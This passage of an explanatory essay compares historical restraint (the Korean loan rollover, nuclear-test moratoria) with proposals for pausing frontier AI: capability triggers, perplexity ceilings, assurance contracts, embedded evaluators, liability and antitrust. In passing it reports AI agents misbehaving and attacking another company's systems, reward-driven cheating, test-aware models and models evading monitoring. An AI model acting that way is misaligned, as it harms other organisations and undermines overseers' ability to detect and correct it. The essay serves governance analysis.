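Korean banks had taken out large short-term loans from foreign banks, expecting the lenders to *roll over* (renew) the loans when they came due. In late 1997 many lenders asked for their money back instead. The Korean banks' short-term foreign debt fell from $62 billion at the end of September to $33 billion at the end of December, according to an evaluation by the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble.

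In mid-December, Korea had only $8.5 billion of usable foreign currency, enough to repay at most about a quarter of what its banks still owed. As in the bank-run model, each lender had reason to pull out if it expected the others to, although they had a good chance of getting their money back if they all stayed.

Governments and the IMF first tried to restore confidence by promising money. On December 4 they announced a $55 billion package, but no government had firmly committed the last $20 billion or so. The IMF's staff had assumed that lenders would renew only 20 percent of their short-term loans. When they learned they could not count on the $20 billion, they raised the figure to 80 percent to make the plan add up. Lenders doubted that the full amount existed and kept withdrawing their money.

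Some foreign bankers in Seoul had already suggested renewing the loans together, but their head offices did not support the idea. The governments of the richest countries were also reluctant, because they feared that pressuring lenders would scare them off other developing economies. They changed their minds only after the first plan had failed and Korea was close to default.

On December 22, the head of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York called in the six largest American banks and urged them to keep lending. They agreed two days later. Lee's *Korea stares into the abyss* describes how banks from other countries joined them. British banks were willing to renew their loans until the end of March, but only if everyone else did. Japanese banks had lent the most and were afraid of being the only ones to stay. William Rhodes of Citibank promised they would not be, and persuaded them to extend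 loans due at the end of the year to January 5. European and Canadian banks then agreed as well. The first promises were short, which limited what each bank could lose by trusting the others.

Central banks and the IMF tracked each bank's renewals every day, and this monitoring was crucial, according to the IMF's evaluation. A bank that stopped renewing could expect the authorities to find out almost immediately, and its own central bank had other ways to put pressure on it. Officials called the arrangement voluntary, but Lee writes that the banks were undeniably coerced.

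By the end of January 1998, Korea and 13 leading banks had agreed on a longer-term solution. Lenders could exchange their short-term loans for loans of one to three years, which the Korean government would guarantee. The new loans paid 2.25 to 2.75 percentage points more than the benchmark rate for lending between banks.

The 13 banks held less than half of the $24 billion in eligible loans, and had to persuade about 200 other lenders to join. The exchange would go ahead automatically if lenders offered at least $20 billion of loans. If they offered less than $18 billion, the lenders that had made offers could vote on whether to proceed. Lenders exchanged about $22 billion. The Korean banks repaid all of it, most of it early, and the government never had to honor its guarantee.

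### How AI differs

| | Recombinant DNA | Nuclear tests | Korean loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who held back | laboratories in a new field | three governments | 13 leading banks and about 200 other lenders |
| Gain from going on | being first to make discoveries | better weapons | repayment before the money ran out |
| What made them stop together | a letter from leaders of the field | matching announcements and a set date | pressure from central banks |
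| How others would see a breach | published results | shock waves and radioactive debris | daily reports on each bank |
| How long it lasted | 7 months | nearly 3 years | about 3 months |
| What ended it | an agreement on safety rules | Soviet tests | longer loans with a guarantee |

Few companies can build the most advanced AI, so far fewer organizations would have to agree to a pause than had to agree to the Korean rollover. But in the Korean case, the lenders' governments all wanted the same outcome, and each had power over its own banks. The American and Chinese governments distrust each other's intentions on AI, and neither has asked its companies to slow down together. The French tests also suggest that a competitor some way behind the leaders can weaken their agreement.

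Training an AI model, like testing a bomb underground, is hard for outsiders to detect. They can see a large data center and estimate its electricity use, but they can't easily tell whether its computers are training a new model or serving customers. The evaluators inside Anthropic can see much more, as the central banks could in 1997, but the evaluators can't punish the company. An AI company can also profit from a secret model by using it for its own research, whereas a biologist had to publish to get credit.

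AI companies would give up far more money by pausing than the biologists did. Boyer co-founded Genentech, one of the first companies to sell products of recombinant DNA, in 1976, after the pause ended. Anthropic has already held its record share sale, and its new shareholders expect it to grow. The Korean lenders also had large sums at stake, but they earned interest while they waited and did not lose their place in a market by leaving their money in Korea.

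An AI company could also abandon a pause faster than a nuclear state could. The Soviet Union needed months to prepare its nuclear tests, and Kennedy doubted that American laboratories could stay ready to resume testing. A company that pauses training can give its engineers and computers other work, then switch them back to training within days or weeks. Rivals would have little warning, but they could restart just as quickly once they noticed.

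These three cases were chosen because rivals held back, so they cannot show how often restraint fails. They would look the same whether rivals had tried six times and succeeded half the time, or tried sixty times and succeeded one time in twenty. The 2023 call for a pause in AI training is one failure. Time's *Doomsday* mentions an older appeal, from 1939, when a handful of physicists asked their colleagues to stop publishing atomic research that could help Germany. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published its results anyway.

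The same problem makes it hard to tell why the successful attempts worked. Respected scientists led both the failed appeal of 1939 and the successful one of 1974, so their prestige alone cannot explain why biologists complied. Daily monitoring probably helped in Korea, but to measure how much, researchers would need to compare Korea with debt crises in which lenders were monitored just as closely and still withdrew.

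## Proposals that could make stepping back pay

In Korea, central banks checked on every lender daily, and the biologists who paused in 1974 had a definite next step planned. AI companies have no such arrangements, but researchers, lawyers and the companies themselves have proposed several. Each would change at least one of four things: how confident a company is that its rivals will stop, how long it would take to discover that one hasn't, how much it would lose by pausing alone, and how likely its own pause is to make others stop.

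A better payoff for pausing alone can make up for a lab's lack of confidence that its rival will pause. In the first section's stag hunt, a lab should pause only if it is more than 50 percent confident that its rival will. If some arrangement raised the payoff for pausing alone from −3 to −2.5, that threshold would fall to 33 percent.

| Proposal | What it mainly changes |
|---|---|
| Public trigger agreed in advance | confidence that rivals will stop at the same time |
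| Assurance contract | cost of pausing alone, and the effect of one company's promise on the others |
| Evaluators inside companies | detection lag |
| Shared winnings and liability | cost of pausing alone |
| Legal speed limit | confidence in rivals, because the law binds them too |
| Antitrust guidance or waiver | legal risk of making any agreement |

### Choosing the moment to stop

A calendar date is the simplest trigger for a pause, but it gives companies a reason to speed up beforehand, as the nuclear powers did before October 31, 1958. It also doesn't adjust to how fast the technology moves. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the prediction error of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by 0.156 a year since then. If planners had used the old trend to set a date one year ahead, companies moving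 at the new rate would have made the year's expected progress in about seven weeks. Dates are more useful for reviewing a pause that has already begun.

A pause triggered by an incident, such as an AI agent breaking into another company's computers, has the advantage that nobody can plan around its timing. When OpenAI paused after its agents misbehaved, it lost time and its rivals did not. If every company had to pause after an incident, a company could also report one without losing its place in the race. But a company that was behind could use a minor incident to halt the leader, so outsiders would have to judge how serious each one was. Somebody also has to notice the incident, and OpenAI took a week to learn of the attack on Hugging Face. Amodei welcomed the White House's steps toward an incident hotline with China, but a call on that line would not oblige either country to slow down.

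The trigger could instead be a measured level of capability, and the companies would have to choose between a freeze and a ceiling. A freeze stops every company where it is when the leader reaches the level, while a ceiling lets each company advance to the level but not beyond it. Suppose the leader is at 100 on some scale, its rival is at 80, both advance at the same speed, and the agreed level is 110. A freeze stops them at 110 and 90, while a ceiling lets both reach 110. Because a freeze preserves any lead, each company has a reason to hurry before it takes effect. Companies have less to gain by hurrying under a ceiling, since their rivals can catch up.

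Critics of slowing down object that it would let a less careful rival catch up. A ceiling would do that, and a careless company at 110 may be more dangerous than a careful one, so the agreement would also need common safety rules for systems at that level. A rival outside the agreement is a bigger problem because it can go past the ceiling. The companies could agree in advance to raise the ceiling if an outsider came within a set distance of it. Gan estimates that a rival six months behind would need about a year to catch a halted leader, so the companies would probably have some time to notice an outsider approaching, provided they could measure its progress.

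If a trigger fails, the companies that paused lose ground and also trust their rivals less. Suppose a lab thinks there is a 60 percent chance that its rival is willing to pause, and that a willing rival would respond to a clear trigger nine times out of ten. If the rival carries on, the lab should lower its estimate to 13 percent. After a vague trigger, which even a willing rival would miss half the time, the estimate would fall only to 43 percent. A clear trigger is more likely to work, but its failure does more lasting damage to trust. Companies could first try pausing for about a week, so that they would lose little ground if their rivals carried on.

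### Measuring how far AI has come

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a ceiling based on how well models predict text. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next *token*, a word or part of a word. Its *log-perplexity*, also called loss, is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave the token that actually came next. A loss of 0.9 corresponds to a typical probability of 41 percent, and a loss of 0.7 to 50 percent.

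In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published the prediction losses of OpenAI's models on text from the company's own codebase, although this helped competitors see where OpenAI stood. He expected further transformative capabilities once the loss fell to between 0.68 and 0.70. He proposed that developers agree not to cross a common limit until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning.

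OpenAI's best internal model had a loss of 0.732 in November. At the rate Cotra and Denain measured, its successors would enter Pachocki's range in two and a half to four months, which leaves little time to negotiate a limit. The trend is somewhat uncertain. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that the philosopher Toby Ord suspected a measurement error behind the sudden acceleration, and that OpenAI admitted it had little test data.

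Companies also divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a word equally well, with a total loss of 1.2. If one splits the word into two tokens and the other into three, their losses per token are 0.6 and 0.4. Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so comparing loss per token would make Anthropic's models look much closer to any limit (Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Measuring loss per character on a shared set of texts would largely solve this.

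Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published loss curves for Anthropic's models and called the measure an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The most important is that it misses what models learn from reinforcement learning after pretraining. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's paper, gives the figures for four older OpenAI models. The capability score combines many benchmarks.

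| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. These figures support Kaplan's point and come from models made by Anthropic's rival, OpenAI, though Anthropic would have reason to dislike a measure that makes its own models look closest to the limit.

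Another drawback is that companies could easily make the loss look worse. Customers do not pay for a low loss, so a company could adjust the end of pretraining to raise it without harming the finished product. By contrast, it could lower its capability score only by selling a worse model or lying about the results. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a model that never uses the letter Z, which could be extremely capable and still have an infinite loss. They think auditors would catch such an obvious trick but might disagree about subtler ones.

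Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, in which a badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat. Anthropic compared four recent models with similar later training. Their scores for misaligned behavior fell from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest, so the models with stronger pretraining behaved better. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary because the largest model was also the most aware that it was being tested. Stronger pretraining also carries a risk, because it lets models do more without writing down reasoning that overseers could read.

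Measuring computing power would not solve the problem. According to Kaplan's paper, algorithms have driven recent gains in capability more than computing has, and Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. California's and New York's AI safety laws use 10²⁶ as their threshold, so they could miss some of the most advanced models. Anthropic has called for a threshold of 10²⁵ since June. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines 36 pretraining innovations and concludes that limits on computing alone are unlikely to slow such innovation dramatically. Kaplan still considers computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need it for experiments. A limit on a company's total research computing would therefore restrain research more than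 a limit on each training run.

Kaplan would keep the loss as an early warning and combine it with capability scores for finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research and how involved humans remain. A combination is harder to game but gives companies more to argue about. Larsen and colleagues note that Pachocki doesn't say who would settle such arguments. They still support his proposal as a start, because companies could correct the standard as they found its weaknesses.

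Any ceiling also leaves companies free to make discoveries they cannot yet use. If a company later broke the agreement, or a spy stole the discoveries, capabilities could jump almost to where they would have been without the pause. Larsen and colleagues argue that a pause can still be worthwhile if the extra time matters more than the faster progress afterward. They would prefer to limit research on pretraining algorithms as well, but new ideas are much harder for evaluators to detect than large training runs.

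### A contract that pays those who sign

An *assurance contract* is a promise that binds only if enough others make the same promise. Lenders in the Korean loan exchange had a similar assurance, because they knew the deal would go ahead automatically only if the others offered enough loans.

Suppose four companies are racing. Compared with what it gets if all four race, each company gains $10 billion if all four pause, loses $6 billion if it pauses while any rival races, and gains $4 billion if it races while the other three pause. Without a contract, a company should pause only if it is more than 50 percent confident that all three rivals will pause too. If the rivals decide independently, each would have to be about 80 percent likely to pause.

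The companies could sign a contract to pause that takes effect only if all four sign. A company that signs could then no longer end up pausing alone. But signing also has drawbacks, such as legal fees and the risk of an antitrust lawsuit, which we count as a loss of 1. A company that expects another to refuse does better to refuse as well, so the plan can still fail if the companies lack confidence in each other.

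In 1998 the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed a remedy, the *dominant assurance contract*, which pays those who signed if too few others join. In this example, each company that signed would then receive 2.

| A company's choice | The other three sign | At least one of them refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Sign an ordinary assurance contract | +9 | −1 |
| Sign a dominant assurance contract | +9 | +1 |
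| Refuse | 0 | 0 |

With the payment, signing is the better choice whatever the others do, so all four sign and the pause begins. Nobody has to be paid, much as deposit insurance costs nothing in the simple bank-run model.

The guarantor must be able to pay $6 billion, which it would owe if three companies signed and one refused. Tabarrok's guarantor is an entrepreneur who collects a fee if all the companies sign. If each company paid $2 billion when the pause began, the guarantor would earn $8 billion, and signing would still be better than refusing. Even if failure always cost the full $6 billion, the offer would be profitable on average if the chance of all four signing were above 43 percent. A foundation might accept worse odds, as might a large investor with shares in all four companies, who would lose little when one overtook another but a great deal in a disaster. A government would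 be the most credible guarantor because it can tax, but the present US government opposes a slowdown.

The contract fails if any company prefers the race to a joint pause. That company would refuse to sign however much the others wanted to stop, perhaps because it thinks the danger is small or expects to win. Requiring only three signatures would remove its veto, but the other three would then pause while it raced, for a payoff of −6 each before the cost of signing. A contract among American companies also leaves out their Chinese rivals, and if it lapses whenever an outsider gets too close, that outsider can end the pause.

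Enforcement matters most if the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that racing against three paused rivals is worth $14 billion instead of $4 billion. Every company would still sign, because a refusal would cancel the pause and leave no paused rivals to exploit, but each could then gain $4 billion by secretly breaking its promise. Each company could therefore deposit a bond that it would forfeit if evaluators found a breach. The bond would have to exceed $4 billion if evaluators caught every breach, and $8 billion if they caught half. But a court would not enforce a contract that broke antitrust law, so the companies would need government approval before they could rely on the bonds.

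### Evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders who test only released models learn about progress late. 机器之心 reported that Anthropic's best internal model scored 186.3 on the company's capability index in November, while its best released model scored 179.4. Released Claude models had improved by 9.5 points since June, so the gap equals about three and a half months of progress at that rate.

The six METR evaluators who began working inside Anthropic in October have company equipment and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not hold shares in the business they evaluate. OpenAI has promised similar access, so each company could eventually learn about the other from people neither company employs.

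Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic told METR it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing.

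The redactions show that openness is difficult in a race, because the details that would best convince a rival that a company had slowed down may also help the rival catch up. An agreement to pace could avoid much of this conflict by having evaluators report only whether the company had stayed below the limit. Rivals would then have to trust the evaluators, which is easier if the same organization works inside every company.

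Evaluators also need to know what to look for. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates its computing power. These measures could show that a company was speeding up before it had a stronger model to test. They may also become more necessary because capabilities are getting harder to measure, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

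The main objection to relying on evaluators is that they could miss a secret project at another site. An inventory of all the company's computers would help, but even small gaps in it matter. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. They could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in 12 days. If the company left 5 percent of them out of the inventory, those 5,000 chips could complete the same run in less than eight months. Better algorithms would make a hidden run of that size more powerful each year. Evaluators can therefore rule out a fast secret project more confidently than a slow one, and they would need employees to tell them about a slow one.

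Monitoring lets companies detect sooner what their rivals are doing, but it does not make anyone willing to stop. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, monitoring helps companies keep an agreement to pace development, but if they barely trust each other, slightly better monitoring can discourage them from stopping first. Companies should therefore agree on what they will do before relying on evaluators to check that they do it.

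### Shared winnings and liability

A company gives up less by holding back if the winner of the race has to share the prize. In the earlier example based on RAND's formula, the winner gets 100 and the loser 20, and a company that accelerates alone has an expected gain of 24. If the added danger brings an expected loss of 15, accelerating is worthwhile. Now suppose the winner has promised to give the loser 20, so that they end up with 80 and 40. This halves the difference between winning and losing, so the expected gain from accelerating alone falls to 12. That is less than the expected loss of 15, so a company whose rival holds back should hold back too.

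A promise to share the winner's prize can turn the race from a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which each company does best to hold back as long as its rival does. But a company whose rival is already accelerating should still accelerate, unless the winner and loser would receive equal shares. The promise may also be worthless if the winner becomes too powerful for any court to control. Companies could instead exchange stock before the race is decided, but companies that own parts of their competitors have less reason to compete on price. A company outside the agreement would still keep the whole prize if it won.

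Liability makes a careless company pay for the harm it causes. Without it, a shared disaster hurts a company that has paused as much as the one responsible. If the careful company did not have to pay for the damage, stepping back would protect it at least partly, as selling before a crash protects a trader.

Liability protects only against disasters that leave a company able to pay. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion runs a 1 percent risk of causing $20 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $200 billion, but the company's expected payment is at most $10 billion because it cannot pay more than it owns. In a disaster that destroyed every company, liability would add nothing to a company's loss. Amodei wants companies to remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have followed all the safety rules, but thinks liability alone is not enough. Mowshowitz agrees on both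 points in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026).

Governments could also fund faster safety research, so that companies would give up less growth by keeping pace with it. This helps in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, but if the hazard rises in proportion to capabilities' lead over safety, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as companies can advance capabilities.

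### A legal speed limit

Amodei's outline for legislation includes a speed limit on *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same. Anthropic already has a rule of waiting before it uses a new frontier model for capabilities research, and the limit would make such a wait a legal requirement. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Amodei proposes 60 to 90 days instead of Anthropic's 14.

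The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) considers a 14-day wait for each new AI generation hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he supposes that AI might need six more generations after self-improvement takes off to reach a critical level. Six 14-day waits would add up to only 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to 12 to 18 months, close to the extra year or two that Amodei said could greatly reduce the risk. The real delay would be shorter, because researchers could keep working with the previous model during each wait.

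How much the rule slows a company also depends on how often it trains a new model. If a frontier model arrived every three months, a 60-day wait would keep the newest one out of capabilities research about two-thirds of the time. A 90-day wait would keep it out almost all the time, so the company would almost always be doing that research with an older model. Evaluators could check compliance from records of how employees and agents use each model, which is probably easier than deciding whether a model has crossed a capability limit. They would still have to decide what counts as capabilities research, since a tool that fixes bugs also helps engineers who build the next model.

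A law would make companies more confident that their American rivals would also wait, because all of them would face the same delay and the same penalties, but it would not bind Chinese companies. Amodei argues that the United States has other ways to slow China down, such as export controls on chips, and a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions. His argument is stronger for a wait of a few months than for an open-ended pause, during which even a distant rival could catch up.

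### What competition law allows

In his September essay, Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that competitors could discuss safety. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or produce less, without considering the reasons for them. They judge most others by the *rule of reason*, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to competition.

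Antitrust law usually lets companies share methods for testing safety or help write a common standard. Agreeing to improve their products more slowly is legally much riskier, even if they do it for safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that they had to ban competitive bidding because low bids would lead to unsafe buildings.

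On September 18, 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, alleging that they had agreed to slow down. Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs built their case almost entirely on the companies' public statements. They call the agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", and treat Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that he knew of the legal risk. They do not claim that the safety concerns are fake. They want triple damages and a court order to stop the alleged agreement. The public statements that create common knowledge among rivals can therefore also become evidence against the companies.

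The companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption. The Trump administration called this "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported that Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the companies' sincerity in asking for more regulation and an exemption at once. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

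Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but thought government guidance would help. A company can already ask the Justice Department for a *business review letter*, which states whether the department intends to challenge a plan. Such a letter would reassure companies about the government but would not stop consumers from suing. One expert warned that industries have often used safety as an excuse for rules that reduce competition. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, lawyer Evan Miller argues that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

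The European Union's main treaty is more explicit, listing limits on "technical development" among the agreements that Article 101 forbids. It makes an exception for agreements that bring progress or other benefits, give consumers a fair share of them, restrict no more than necessary and leave enough competition. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) explains that companies can no longer ask Brussels to confirm in advance that they qualify, because the EU abolished individual exemptions in 2004. The EU has since given some protection to common standards on sustainability, but not on AI safety. Companies with an American waiver would therefore still be exposed in Europe.

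| Action | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Slowing down alone | generally allowed | generally allowed |
| Sharing safety tests | usually allowed | usually allowed if commercial plans stay private |
| Agreeing to develop more slowly | high legal risk | high legal risk unless the exception applies |
| Asking together for a law | allowed | allowed |
| Obeying a law that sets the pace | allowed | allowed |

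Critics rightly warn that a broad antitrust exemption could protect the largest companies, since rivals who are allowed to discuss how fast to develop can also discuss prices and customers. A narrow waiver could cover only safety limits, expire after a year or two, and require the companies to give regulators a record of every meeting. A limit set by law would carry less legal risk, because companies that obey the same law have not made an agreement with one another. It could still favor incumbents if a start-up had to pay for the same evaluators and reports as Anthropic. Lawmakers could reduce that advantage by applying the expensive requirements only near the frontier and by setting a ceiling rather than a freeze, so that newcomers could still catch up.
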